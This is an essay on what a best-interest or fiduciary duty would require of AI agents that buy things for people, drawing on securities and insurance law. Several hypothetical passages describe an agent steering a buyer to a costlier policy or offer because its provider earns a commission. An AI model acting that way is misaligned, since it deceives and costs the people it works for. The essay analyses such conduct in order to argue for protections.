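# What a best-interest duty would require of AI agents that make purchases for people

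## Buying agents and the four standards that could govern them

A buying agent is an AI system that selects a product for a person and can complete the purchase. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok all placed orders for shoppers in the autumn of 2026. The buyer is the person the agent buys for. The provider is the company that offers the agent, and it may have trained the underlying model itself or may rent it from another company, the developer. For most goods, no law requires the provider or the developer to make sure the agent picks what is best for the buyer. But stockbrokers and people who sell insurance have long worked under rules about what they may recommend and to whom. Those rules vary in strictness, and much of the argument over AI agents depends on how strict a rule people have in mind when they say that an agent should act in its user's interest.

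### From request to return

An agent, like a chatbot, runs on a large language model. A chatbot returns text and waits for the next prompt. According to *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford University policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), an agent also works through many steps toward a goal, calls outside tools and keeps information from one task to the next, with little human involvement.

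Suppose a 68-year-old woman with a heart condition asks an agent, in one sentence, to buy insurance for a $4,000 trip. Her request leaves out nearly everything the agent needs to know. Any delegation leaves gaps. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) explains that agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, deals with them by giving a human representative implied authority to do whatever he or she reasonably understands the task to need. For example, someone told to send a document overnight may pick the courier. An AI agent has to infer what was left out or ask.

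The second stage is to gather facts about the buyer. The agent can ask her questions or search whatever she has given it access to, which according to Genasci Smith and colleagues may include financial records, health information and old messages. Current agents do this poorly. In the autumn of 2026, the payments company Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips each. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or suggestion that suited the shopper's needs. Many agents misread preferences or failed to ask obvious questions, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. An agent that never learns of the buyer's heart condition can't tell that a policy excluding it is a poor buy.

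Next the agent searches and compares. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, according to a Meta statement quoted in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). For insurance, comparing means reading the exclusions as well as the prices. Then the agent chooses, cutting a long list down to one item or a few, and the buyer may never see what it dropped.

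Agents pay in one of two ways. Some operate the store's web pages as a person would, while others use a commerce protocol, a shared technical format through which the store hands its checkout to the agent. In Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which covers the fraud-prevention company's network of merchants, the share of agent orders that went through store pages rose from 15% in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Forter first detected orders from Muse, which shops through store pages, in the week of September 21.

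Providers also differ in how much discretion they give agents to complete a purchase without the customer's approval. Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even when the shopper has saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). OpenAI's Wallet, by Wahba's account, lets an agent pay on its own within the customer's limits. But approval protects customers less than it seems to, because a buyer who approves the one policy on her screen learns nothing about the policies she wasn't shown.

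Returns and complaints come last. Muse can pay through Link, a checkout service from the payments company Stripe. PPC Land reports that Link's protections include free returns and cover for damaged or lost items. These help a buyer whose television arrives cracked, but a buyer may not notice that an insurance policy has the wrong exclusion until they claim on it.

Few people have yet let an agent handle this whole process. Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, puts agents' share of online transactions at 0.4% by number and 0.2% by value, apparently from Forter's data. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports one order in 6,150, about 25 times lower than Huxiu's share by number. Huxiu's two percentages are also odd because Forter's average order is $218 through an agent and $98 for a direct purchase, and larger orders should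 make up a larger share of value than of number. These figures support little more than an estimate of "well under 1%". Surveys of willingness also vary widely. Gartner (2026) found that at most 11% of 322 US consumers would let AI make purchase decisions, even for things like household supplies, while ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 in which 69% would let AI buy something without their approving that transaction. The results depend a good deal on the wording. In an Accenture survey that Chain Store Age reports, 32% would let an agent make the final choice within set limits if they made the payment themselves, and 9% would let it pay as well. What people have done is probably a better guide than what they say they would do. In research that CXM (2026) describes, 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had tried it.

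### Three policies under four standards

Suppose the agent's search for the 68-year-old turns up three policies. Policy A costs $90 and excludes existing illnesses. Policy B costs $140, covers them, and pays the provider $35 for the sale. Policy C costs $125, gives the same cover as B and pays the provider nothing. The table shows which of them the agent could buy if each standard governed the sale. (Which one really governs a travel policy varies with the place and the seller.)

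| Standard | What the provider owes the buyer | Policy A, $90 | Policy B, $140 | Policy C, $125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's-length sale | No deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitability | A product that fits her; there may be many | No | Yes | Yes |
| Best interest | A careful recommendation that does not put the provider's interest ahead of hers | No | No | Yes |
| Fiduciary duty | Loyalty and care in all the affairs she has entrusted to it | No | No | Yes |

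In an arm's-length sale, the ordinary relation between a shop and its customer, each side looks after itself and the seller's main duty is not to lie. In the United States this duty comes largely from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bars unfair or deceptive practices. All three policies meet this standard, as long as nobody tells the buyer that A covers her heart. But the Commission's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosure of connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation, and an agent that recommends B without disclosing that the provider collects $35 might well breach them. Genasci Smith and colleagues think the guidelines should in theory apply to agents but see no sign yet of whether regulators will enforce them that way. The Commission's AI cases that they describe concerned exaggerated marketing claims, not undisclosed payments.

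European law has a different gap. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, the think tank CERRE's summary of a paper by the law professor Christoph Busch, points out that EU consumer law assumes a human makes the purchasing decision. The law protects consumers against manipulative page designs but has no equivalent protection for the agents that shop on their behalf.

The suitability standard rules out Policy A. It requires a seller to have a reasonable basis, gained by adequate inquiry, for believing that the product fits the customer. Policy A saves the buyer $35 compared with C, but she could lose the full $4,000 if heart trouble forced her to cancel. The saving would justify that risk only if the chance of such a loss were below 35/4,000, or 0.875% (about 1 in 114). Medical bills on the trip would lower the threshold further. Someone with a known heart condition has little reason to assume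 her risk is that low, so the cheapest policy is a bad fit. Policy B passes because it covers what she needs, and a suitability rule does not require the seller to find the best of the products that fit. The provider may pick B over C for the sake of the $35.

A best-interest duty would forbid recommending policy B, because it costs $15 more than policy C for identical cover. The best-known rule of this type is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 conduct rule for US brokers who advise retail customers. The standard allows commissions and does not require buying whatever costs least. If C cost $145 instead of $125, B would be the better buy, and the provider could ordinarily recommend it and keep the $35 commission, as long as it dealt properly with the conflict of interest, meaning the incentive that could have led it to favour a worse choice.

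A fiduciary duty leads to the same choice among these three policies as a best-interest duty, but it also limits what the provider may gain from that choice. According to Riedl and Desai, a fiduciary must act only for the other person's benefit within the relationship and may not take material benefits from the position. They give the example of a person sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000, bills the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. This is a breach even though the customer pays what she expected to pay. So if Policy C were withdrawn and B became the best cover left, a strict fiduciary could keep the $35 only with the buyer's informed consent.

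A fiduciary duty also covers how the provider uses what it learns while serving a customer. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that a lawyer who uses a client's information to trade stocks breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client isn't harmed. A provider that bought Policy C for the 68-year-old and then sold information about her heart condition to an advertiser would breach its fiduciary duty, even though it would have met a duty that covered only recommendations.

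### Care and loyalty

Both of the stricter standards contain two separate duties. The duty of care concerns whether the agent asked enough about the buyer's needs, searched widely enough, and compared the options competently. The duty of loyalty concerns whose benefit the agent's work served.

Suppose the agent buys Policy B, which leaves the buyer $15 worse off than necessary. The agent failed in care if it checked only two insurers and never found C. It failed in loyalty if it found C but chose B because B pays $35. The buyer's receipt looks the same in both cases, but a wider search fixes only the failure of care. If the agent is disloyal, making it more capable might only help it steer her more smoothly.

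Disloyalty can look like a careless search. A provider could restrict the agent's search to insurers that pay the provider a commission. The model would then compare those insurers' policies fairly and buy B, with no built-in preference for the commission. The disloyalty lies in the provider's decision about where the agent may look.

Examples of buying agents that were careless but not disloyal are easy to find. Riedl and Desai cite a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees, which they class as a tool exceeding its user's wishes. Visa's shopping test, as Wahba describes it, also concerns only care. It measured whether the product fit the shopper, which is close to a test of suitability. An agent could have scored well and still favoured sellers who paid its provider.

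Staying within the buyer's instructions is a separate requirement, and meeting it does not by itself satisfy either duty. Riedl and Desai imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $450 and $425, and chooses the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The order is within the limit, but a human representative who did the same would have violated the duty of loyalty. Spending caps like those in OpenAI's Wallet therefore limit the damage without making the agent more loyal. For example, a $150 cap on the travel insurance would allow all three policies.

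### What the law now requires

A general best-interest duty for buying agents is a proposal, and no US statute imposes one on the provider of an agent that orders televisions or groceries. Human professionals already owe such a duty when they recommend some regulated products, such as securities under Regulation Best Interest, and fiduciary duties apply in parts of finance and health care. Genasci Smith and colleagues, who want a duty of loyalty for agents in high-stakes consumer settings, doubt that judges will extend agency law to providers and developers on their own, because the law treats software as an instrument of its user and an agency relationship requires the user to have direct control over what the representative does. They conclude that the duty would have to come from legislation or regulation, and that it should fall on the companies because an AI agent has no assets to pay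 a judgment.

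## How brokers came to owe suitable, then best-interest, recommendations

US stockbrokers have owed their retail customers a best-interest duty since June 2020. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created the duty, building on rules that it and the courts had worked out case by case since the 1940s. Some of the questions in those cases, such as whether anyone has to prove that an adviser meant harm, also arise with buying agents.

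### Fair dealing and hidden interests

Charles Hughes & Company sold securities over the counter, meaning directly to customers rather than through an exchange. According to Quimbee's case brief, *Charles Hughes & Co. v. SEC*, the firm solicited unsophisticated customers and charged them far more than the market price, without disclosing that price, the markup or its profit. It is unclear whether the firm ever told an outright lie. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, still ruled for the SEC in 1943. It held that a firm that opens for business as a broker implicitly promises to deal fairly with its customers, and that a hidden markup of that size breaks the promise. Lawyers call this the shingle theory, after the signboard that a business hangs outside its door.

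The ruling depended on how little the customers could find out for themselves. In *Hanly v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1969), the Second Circuit traced the Hughes duty to the difficulties of over-the-counter stocks and described it as a duty not to take advantage of customers whose confidence the seller has won. A buyer whose AI agent shows her only one travel insurance policy is closer to the position of Hughes's customers than to that of a shopper who can compare prices in a store.

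Twenty years after Hughes, the Supreme Court heard a case about an adviser whose advice may have been sound. Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year. According to *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963), the firm bought a stock shortly before recommending it for long-term investment on six occasions between March and November 1960. Each time, the price rose within a few days and the firm sold at a profit, without telling its subscribers about its trades. The SEC sought a court order requiring the firm to disclose such trades. The lower courts refused because the SEC hadn't shown that the firm intended to injure its clients or that any of them had lost money.

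The Supreme Court reversed, with one justice dissenting. The majority held that Congress had recognised investment advisers as fiduciaries, who owe clients full and fair disclosure of all material facts. The SEC therefore did not have to prove intent or loss. The firm argued that it had honestly believed in its recommendations, but the majority considered this irrelevant. An adviser who profits from a short-run jump in price may favour stocks that are likely to jump, perhaps without noticing it, and clients can weigh that risk only if they know about it. The majority also doubted that a court could determine an adviser's motives.

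This reasoning applies rather well to AI agents. It would be hard to establish whether a language model "meant" to favour Policy B to earn the provider $35, but under the logic of *Capital Gains* nobody would have to. It would be enough that the provider did not disclose a payment that depended on the choice.

The 1963 ruling covered investment advisers, who typically charge a recurring percentage of the assets they manage. Brokers, who typically charge a commission on each trade, owed no fiduciary duty under federal law, as the Second Circuit noted in *XY Planning Network, LLC v. SEC* (2020). State law sometimes went further. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), courts have generally treated brokers as fiduciaries when they have discretion or control over a customer's assets, or a relationship of trust and confidence with the customer. An AI agent allowed to make payments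 on its own has similar discretion.

### Grounds for a recommendation

*Hanly* concerned five salesmen who sold shares in U.S. Sonics, a maker of electronic devices, from September 1962 to August 1963. The company had never finished a year in profit and was insolvent throughout that period. Its main prospect was a ceramic filter for radio circuits, which it lacked the money to produce. The salesmen knew that the company was losing money, but they told customers that the stock would double, and one of them said that Sonics was already earning $1 a share. Their sources included the company's president and an anonymous 14-page report with no financial statements. Sonics went bankrupt in December 1963. The SEC barred four of the men from working for any broker and the fifth for 60 days, and the Second Circuit upheld every penalty.

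Under the rule from the case, a salesman may not recommend a security without an adequate and reasonable basis, and by recommending it he implies that he has investigated. He must disclose the bad news he knows and any he could reasonably have discovered. If he lacks essential information, he must tell the customer so and explain the resulting risk. He can't rely blindly on the issuing company for his facts, and a small new company needs more checking than an old one. The customer's sophistication doesn't lower the standard. It didn't help one of the salesmen that his commissions on Sonics would have been negligible, or that he hoped the stock would make money for his customers so that they would refer others to him.

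In the later case *Hiller v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the court rejected a broker's argument that the issue was whether his firm had reasonable grounds to believe its statements were untrue or misleading. A broker needs grounds for believing in the recommendation, and unconfirmed rumours don't supply them. Under *Hanly* and *Hiller*, a language model would not be justified in repeating a seller's product page just because nothing suggested the page was false.

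Those cases were mainly about what the seller knew of the product, but a well-researched product can still be wrong for the person buying it. The SEC separated these two problems in its 1989 decision on F.J. Kaufman & Company, a brokerage that had recommended buying stock with borrowed money while selling options on the same stock. The SEC held that a recommendation can fail because the strategy suits nobody or because it doesn't suit the particular customer, and found that Kaufman's strategy failed for the first reason.

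Both tests are now in the rulebook of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which the US brokerage industry regulates itself. FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, which took effect in July 2012, contains three tests:

- Reasonable-basis suitability: after reasonable diligence, the broker must have grounds to believe that the recommendation suits at least some investors. A broker who doesn't understand the risks and rewards of a product breaks the rule by recommending it.
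- Customer-specific suitability: the broker must have grounds to believe that the recommendation suits this customer, given a profile that includes her age, finances, experience, time horizon and tolerance for risk.
- Quantitative suitability: a series of transactions must not be excessive when taken together, even if each one would be suitable alone.

The rule covers only securities, but the travel insurance example shows how the tests differ. A policy whose exclusions removed all its cover would fail the reasonable-basis test. Policy A, which excludes existing illnesses, passes that test because it may be a sensible purchase for a healthy 25-year-old. It fails the customer-specific test for a 68-year-old with a heart condition. An agent that bought her four overlapping policies for the same trip would fail the quantitative test, even if each policy would have been fine alone.

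A brokerage can't disclaim any of these responsibilities. If the same provision applied to agents, a provider couldn't avoid the duty by telling buyers in its terms of service to check every purchase themselves. FINRA relaxes the customer-specific test for institutions that can evaluate the risks and that affirm they are using their own judgment, but retail customers don't have this option.

These duties apply only to recommendations, a term that neither FINRA nor the SEC has formally defined. The SEC considers whether an investor could reasonably view a message as a call to action, and whether it would reasonably influence her to trade. The more closely the broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation. According to FINRA's guidance on the rule, a broker who trades for a customer without informing her has implicitly recommended the trade. By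 the same logic, an AI agent that buys something within its spending limit without asking has implicitly recommended what it bought.

### From suitable to best interest

By 2010 the services of brokers and investment advisers had become hard to tell apart, but advisers owed clients a fiduciary duty while brokers owed them only suitable recommendations. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of that year, allowed the SEC to write new standards for both. The agency's staff recommended a single fiduciary standard in 2011.

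The commissioners decided against it, mainly because they worried that a fiduciary standard would push brokers out of commission-based business and leave some customers with worse options. For example, a customer who pays a one-time commission of $500 on a $10,000 investment does better than she would with a 1% annual fee if she holds the investment for more than about five years. The SEC also pointed to how firms had responded to a stricter rule for retirement accounts, which the Department of Labor adopted in 2016 and a court struck down in 2018. In a study of 21 firms by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, 53% had reduced or eliminated customers' access to brokerage advice in response to the rule. SIFMA's members had an interest in showing that the rule did harm, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, the concern applies to buying agents too, because a provider that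 can't take commissions may charge its users a subscription, and people who buy little could pay more.

The SEC proposed its own rule in April 2018, received more than 6,000 comment letters, and adopted the final version in June 2019, by a vote of three to one according to *Appellate panel gives green light to Regulation Best Interest* (Maine, 2020).

Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker that recommends a securities transaction or investment strategy to a retail customer must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation, without placing its own interest ahead of the customer's. The broker satisfies this general obligation only by satisfying all four of the rule's narrower obligations.

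The disclosure obligation requires the broker to tell the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, the material facts about their relationship and the broker's conflicts of interest. These include the fees the customer will pay and any important limits on what the broker will recommend. Under the care obligation, the broker must use reasonable diligence, care and skill to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that the recommendation is in this customer's best interest. The conflict of interest obligation requires written policies for identifying conflicts and then disclosing, reducing or eliminating them, depending on the type. The compliance obligation requires the firm to have and enforce written policies for following the rule as a whole.

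For the 68-year-old's insurance, the rule would require the provider to tell her about the $35 it earns on Policy B and about any insurers the agent leaves out. The agent would have to learn of her heart condition, read the exclusions and compare B with C. The provider would also need procedures to keep the agent from choosing a policy because of the $35. A provider that told her about the $35 and then bought B anyway would still break the rule.

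The table sets the text of Rule 2111 beside what the SEC added.

| | Rule 2111 (suitability) | Regulation Best Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the product | Suitable for the customer | In the customer's best interest, without the broker's interest coming first |
| Cost | Not named in the rule | The broker must consider it, along with other factors |
| Alternatives | Not named in the rule | The broker should consider reasonable alternatives that it offers |
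| Conflicts of interest | No separate obligation | Written policies to disclose, reduce or eliminate them |
| Choice of account | Not named in the rule | Covers recommendations to open an account or move retirement savings |

FINRA Rule 2111 no longer applies to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, so it now matters mostly for customers other than individuals investing for themselves. As of late November 2026, FINRA's published text of the rule still included this exception and listed no amendment after June 2020.

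### A standard without a definition

The rule does not define "best interest". Many people who wrote to the SEC wanted a definition but disagreed about what it should be. Some wanted brokers to recommend the most beneficial product available. A majority of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee proposed a milder standard, under which brokers should recommend what they reasonably believe to be the best of the options available to them. More than one option might qualify.

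The SEC rejected both, reasoning that what is best for one customer may not be best for another, so any fixed definition would be wrong for some customers. It also noted that investment advisers' fiduciary duty has worked well without such a definition. It offered the four obligations and a good deal of guidance instead. A broker need not find the single best product or evaluate every alternative, including those that other firms sell. It may recommend a product that costs the customer more or pays the broker more if it has a reasonable basis to believe that other features make the product best for her. But a firm can't excuse a recommendation that fails the standard by pointing to its narrow range of products.

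The SEC also dropped a test of motive from its 2018 proposal, under which a broker would break the rule if its own interest "predominantly motivated" a recommendation. Commenters objected that this would require an inquiry into intent, which the SEC had said it would not need to prove. The final rule relies instead on an objective assessment of the facts. This is close to the Supreme Court's 1963 position that the SEC did not have to prove an investment adviser intended to harm clients.

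That assessment is made as of the time of the recommendation, not in hindsight. If the agent buys Policy C after a proper search and the insurer collapses unforeseeably a month later, the purchase still met the standard. If the agent buys Policy A without asking about the buyer's health, it failed the standard, even if she has a trouble-free holiday and comes out $35 ahead. The SEC had already taken a similar approach in *Hanly*, where it gave little weight to whether a customer had actually lost money. To judge agents this way, a regulator has to know what information the agent had when it chose, which a receipt doesn't show.

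Because the duty applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, the broker need not monitor the customer's account afterwards unless it has agreed to. An investment adviser's fiduciary duty, by contrast, generally includes continuing advice and monitoring. Under the brokers' rule, an AI agent that bought a good annual insurance policy would have no duty to check for a better one before the renewal date, unless its provider had promised that it would.

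### The challenge in court

Before the rule took effect, seven states, the District of Columbia, a network of investment advisers called XY Planning Network and one of its members, Ford Financial Solutions, asked the Second Circuit to strike it down. They argued that the Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to hold brokers to the same fiduciary standard as advisers.

The states argued that conflicted advice would lower investment returns and therefore their tax revenue, but the Second Circuit found this harm too speculative to let them sue. It let Ford sue because Ford's claim was more concrete. Ford had been attracting clients by advertising its fiduciary duty, and brokers could now advertise that they too acted in their customers' "best interests" while having lighter obligations. Providers of buying agents could exploit the same ambiguity, since few shoppers will know which legal standard such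 a phrase refers to.

On June 26, 2020, four days before brokers had to comply, the court upheld the rule, with one judge dissenting in part. It based its reading of the statute largely on the word "may". One provision of the Dodd-Frank Act gave the SEC broad power to address standards of care, and another let it adopt a uniform fiduciary standard, but neither required it to act. The challengers also argued that the SEC had neglected evidence that customers can't tell the standards apart. The judges found that the SEC had considered this evidence but given more weight to cost and choice. They described the challengers' preference for a fiduciary standard as a policy disagreement. That is reasonable as law, but it means the decision offers little evidence about which standard protects customers better.

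### Whether the rule is suitability renamed

Critics called the SEC's proposal "suitability-plus" and asked for what they considered a true best-interest standard. Much of their argument was about wording. The Dodd-Frank Act describes a standard under which brokers act "without regard to" their own financial interest, while the SEC proposed that a broker must not place its interest "ahead of" the customer's. Critics thought this would let brokers keep serving their own interests as long as they didn't put them first. Some members of Congress complained that the SEC hadn't explained what brokers would have to do differently.

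The SEC answered that it had not intended a weaker standard. It feared that people would misread "without regard to" as a ban on every conflict, and therefore on commissions. It argued that its own wording matches how it describes the duty of loyalty that investment advisers owe. It also listed what was new, including the express duty to consider cost and the requirement to reduce some conflicts, whereas earlier federal rules had mostly required only disclosure.

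In principle, the SEC has the stronger argument, because only a best-interest rule stops the provider from choosing Policy B over C. But those two policies are easy to compare because their cover is identical. If B also came with a 24-hour helpline, a provider could argue that the helpline was worth $15 to a woman with a heart condition, and it might be right. When products differ in several ways and the standard is undefined, the seller can easily find a reason for the choice that pays it more. How much the new rule changes therefore depends on how regulators enforce it.

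The SEC brought the first substantive enforcement case in June 2022, when it sued Western International Securities and five of its brokers. According to the SEC (2022), the firm had sold $13.3 million of L Bonds, an unrated, high-risk debt security, to retirees and other retail investors between July 2020 and April 2021. PLANADVISER, a trade publication, reports the allegation that the brokers recommended the bonds to customers with fixed incomes and moderate risk tolerance, although the issuer described them as illiquid and suitable only for people with substantial financial resources. The SEC alleged that the brokers had not done enough to understand the bonds, that the firm had no reasonable basis for recommending them to at least seven customers, and that its written policies were inadequate. Western replied that it had complied with the rule.

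InvestmentNews' *SEC takes first substantive Reg BI enforcement action* (2022) reports that investor advocates disagreed about whether the case fulfilled the rule's promises. The doubts were reasonable, because failing to understand a product already breached the reasonable-basis test in Rule 2111, and selling risky bonds to cautious retirees breached its customer-specific test. The case therefore did little to show what the best-interest duty adds when a broker picks the worse of two suitable products. But it is weak evidence that the rule adds nothing, since a regulator has good reason to start with a case it expects to win.

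The defendants argued that the rule was too vague to give them fair notice of what it required, and the judge refused the SEC's request to strike that defence, according to the Texas Lawbook. The parties settled before the court ruled on the defence or decided how much diligence and care the rule demands. Under the terms the SEC (2024) announced, Western admitted nothing, accepted a permanent injunction, gave up $34,468 in commissions and fees, and paid a $160,000 penalty. Each of the five brokers paid a $12,500 penalty and gave up the commissions earned on the bonds. Excluding interest and the brokers' commissions, these payments total about $257,000, or roughly 2% of the value of the bonds the firm had sold.

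## What people who sell insurance owe their customers

Two kinds of law govern people who sell insurance in the United States. The older is common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, which covers every kind of policy. It requires a producer (the legal term for a licensed insurance agent or broker) to get the coverage a customer asks for, but usually doesn't require him to advise her on what to ask for. The newer is state regulation of recommendations, which covers only a few products, mainly annuities (contracts that turn savings into income). It doesn't cover travel insurance, so if a human producer sold the 68-year-old her policy, his duties to her would depend largely on the common law.

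### The cover the customer requested

Thomas Murphy co-owned a golf course in New York State. In 1990 his insurer warned that it might cancel his personal car insurance because of his children's driving records. He moved his son's car onto the golf course's commercial policy, which paid at most $500,000 per accident. The next year the son was in a crash in Florida that killed one person and seriously injured several others. Murphy said he had to pay about $202,000 himself, including legal fees. He sued Donald Kuhn, the producer who had handled his personal insurance since 1977, for failing to advise him to buy more cover.

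In *Murphy v. Kuhn* (1997), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, unanimously held that an insurance agent must obtain the coverage a client requests within a reasonable time or say that he can't. The agent has no continuing duty to "advise, guide or direct" the client to buy more. The court ruled against Murphy, who had never asked Kuhn for a higher coverage limit and hadn't met him about the golf course's insurance for some 12 years.

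The court left the responsibility with customers, reasoning that they know their own assets better than a producer does and are not at much of a disadvantage in questioning what he does for them. It also worried that a wider duty would bring a flood of lawsuits and make producers close to guarantors.

A producer who received the 68-year-old's one-sentence request for trip insurance could probably meet this duty by selling her Policy A, the $90 policy that excludes existing illnesses, because trip insurance is all she asked for. Selling it would breach the duty only if she had asked for a policy that covered her heart condition. So the common law ordinarily requires less than the suitability standard that stockbrokers worked under for decades.

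### When a producer must advise

There is an exception for a "special relationship" between producer and client. Bellacosa listed three situations in which courts elsewhere had found a duty to advise:

- The client pays the producer for consultation, separately from the premiums.
- The two discuss a question about the cover, and the client relies on the producer's expertise.
- They deal with each other over a long period, in a way that would tell a reasonable producer that the client is seeking his advice and specially relying on it.

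The court didn't decide when New York would recognise such a relationship, because Murphy's case would have failed anyway. It returned to the question 17 years later, in Deborah Voss's lawsuit against her insurance broker, CH Insurance.

According to the New York Court of Appeals' *Voss v. Netherlands Ins. Co* (2014), Voss met the broker's representative in 2004 to discuss insurance for her modelling agencies. He asked for sales figures to work out how much business interruption cover she needed. This cover insures against income lost while a business can't operate. He recommended a limit of $75,000 per incident. When she asked whether that was enough, he allegedly said that it was and that the firm would review the figure each year as her business grew.

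In 2006 Voss bought a building more than twice the size of her old premises and planned two more businesses there. The broker renewed the policy with the same $75,000 limit. The roof failed twice in the spring of 2007, and the policy renewed that April had a limit of only $30,000. Voss says that she questioned the cut and that a second representative promised to look into it. The roof failed again in February 2008.

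The lower courts dismissed her claim against the broker. The Court of Appeals reversed 4–3 and let the claim proceed, without deciding whether the broker was liable. Barclay Damon's *Insurance Broker's Liability Expanded by the New York State Court of Appeals* (2014), a law firm's note on the case, explains that the majority found enough evidence of a special relationship to require a trial. The evidence fitted the second of the three situations because Voss had asked about a particular limit and relied on the answer. The broker argued that she already knew her limits, but JD Supra reports that the court considered this "wholly irrelevant" if a special relationship existed. This matters for buying agents because a provider might otherwise defend a poor purchase by pointing out that the customer saw the policy and tapped "approve".

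Judge Smith, dissenting in *Voss v. Netherlands Insurance*, thought any special relationship had ended before the losses. He reasoned that the 2004 advice had been sound, that Voss knew she was no longer getting advice, and that an unpaid promise to keep advising her was not binding. He also objected that brokers earn modest commissions and that suits like this one could make them "a kind of backup insurer". The travel example partly supports this objection. A provider earning $35 a policy would need the commissions from 115 sales to cover one lost $4,000 trip.

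### Whether an AI agent would meet those conditions

Chatbots are not licensed as insurance producers, and courts may decline to apply these cases to software at all. The discussion that follows assumes they would apply them.

A fee for advice would be the hardest condition to meet. A provider that sold an insurance-shopping service for a monthly fee would probably qualify. A provider whose general subscription also covered essay editing and holiday plans could argue that nobody had paid it for insurance advice. A provider that offered its agent for free and earned commissions would not meet the condition. This is an awkward result, because the provider with the clearest financial reason to favour Policy B would be the least likely to owe a duty on this ground.

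The test of whether the customer relied on the agent about a specific question is much easier to meet. If the 68-year-old asks whether a policy covers her heart and the agent says it does, her position is close to Voss's, and the chat log would record what was said, which the parties usually dispute. An agent that asks about her health and then recommends a policy would probably create the relationship too, as Voss's broker may have done by asking for her sales figures.

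A buyer who types one sentence and leaves the rest to the agent relies on it completely, in the everyday sense. But under *Murphy*, a customer's "lack of initiative or personal indifference" is the opposite of justifiable reliance. The people who delegate most could therefore get the least protection, and a provider could limit its liability by building an agent that asks fewer questions. A legal duty for buying agents should avoid both results.

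As for a long course of dealing, an agent that stores information between tasks might build a detailed picture of its user within weeks. But length alone isn't enough, since Kuhn had insured Murphy's family for more than a decade. The duty depends on notice that the client wants and depends on advice. An agent's provider could have that notice if the agent had already chosen the buyer's last four travel policies, but five years of ordering detergent would hardly give it notice about insurance.

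The policy reasons behind *Murphy* are also weaker for AI agents. Murphy knew more about his assets than Kuhn did, but an agent with access to a user's bank records and old messages may know as much about her assets as she remembers. And she can't easily question the agent's choice of policy when she never saw the options. These are good arguments for extending the duty to advise, but they are not yet law.

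### From sales to older people to a best-interest rule

State regulators treated annuities differently. Many annuities impose a surrender charge, a penalty for withdrawing money in the early years, which can make a badly chosen annuity very costly for an older person who needs her savings.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate, writes model regulations that are binding only in states that adopt them. According to the NAIC's *Project History* (2020), the annuity rule began as a broader proposal. After a 2000 white paper, a working group drafted suitability standards for both life insurance and annuities. Its parent committee found too little support for the draft, since most states had never had such a standard, and narrowed it to regulators' main concern, which was sales of annuities to older people. The narrower version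 became Model Regulation 275 in 2003. In 2006 the NAIC extended it to buyers of all ages. A 2010 revision added training for producers and clarified that an insurer remains responsible for compliance even when it hires another firm to do the work.

The 2020 revision replaced suitability with a best-interest standard that the NAIC described as more than suitability but "not a fiduciary standard". It was partly a response to the Department of Labor's retirement-account rule, and it borrowed heavily from Regulation Best Interest. Its general obligation is nearly the same as that regulation's, except that the producer also may not put the insurer's financial interest ahead of the consumer's. The Iowa Insurance Division's *Rule making related to best interest standard for insurance professionals*, which put the model into Iowa law, sets out four obligations.

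1. Care. The producer must know the consumer's finances, needs and objectives, and make a reasonable inquiry into the options available to him. He must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommended annuity "effectively addresses" her needs over the life of the product, and he must tell her why he recommends it.
2. Disclosure. Before the sale he must explain his role, what he may sell, whether he works with one insurer or several, and how he earns his money. He has to estimate the amount only if she asks.
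3. Conflicts of interest. He must avoid material conflicts, or manage and disclose them, but the definition leaves out commissions and other compensation.
4. Documentation. He must record the recommendation and the reasons for it.

A producer who meets all four has, by definition, acted in the consumer's best interest, which makes the model weaker than its name suggests. Suppose it covered travel insurance and the provider could sell both Policy B and Policy C. Policy B effectively addresses the buyer's needs, and the $35 commission doesn't count as a material conflict. A regulator could object that cost is one of the factors a producer must weigh and that B costs $15 more for the same cover. But the provider would have a reasonable defence, which it wouldn't have under the ordinary meaning of "best interest".

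The provider's position would be better still if it had no contract with the insurer that issues Policy C, because the care obligation doesn't require a producer to consider products he isn't authorised to sell. A provider that limited its agent to insurers who pay commissions would have to disclose how many insurers it deals with, but it could meet the care obligation without considering other insurers' policies.

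Replacing one annuity with another gets closer scrutiny because each exchange can earn the producer a new commission and cost the customer a surrender charge. The producer must consider whether the new product would substantially benefit the customer compared with the old one, and whether the customer has made another exchange in the past 60 months (36 under Iowa's previous rule). Like a broker, the producer has no duty to monitor the product after the sale unless he has agreed to do so.

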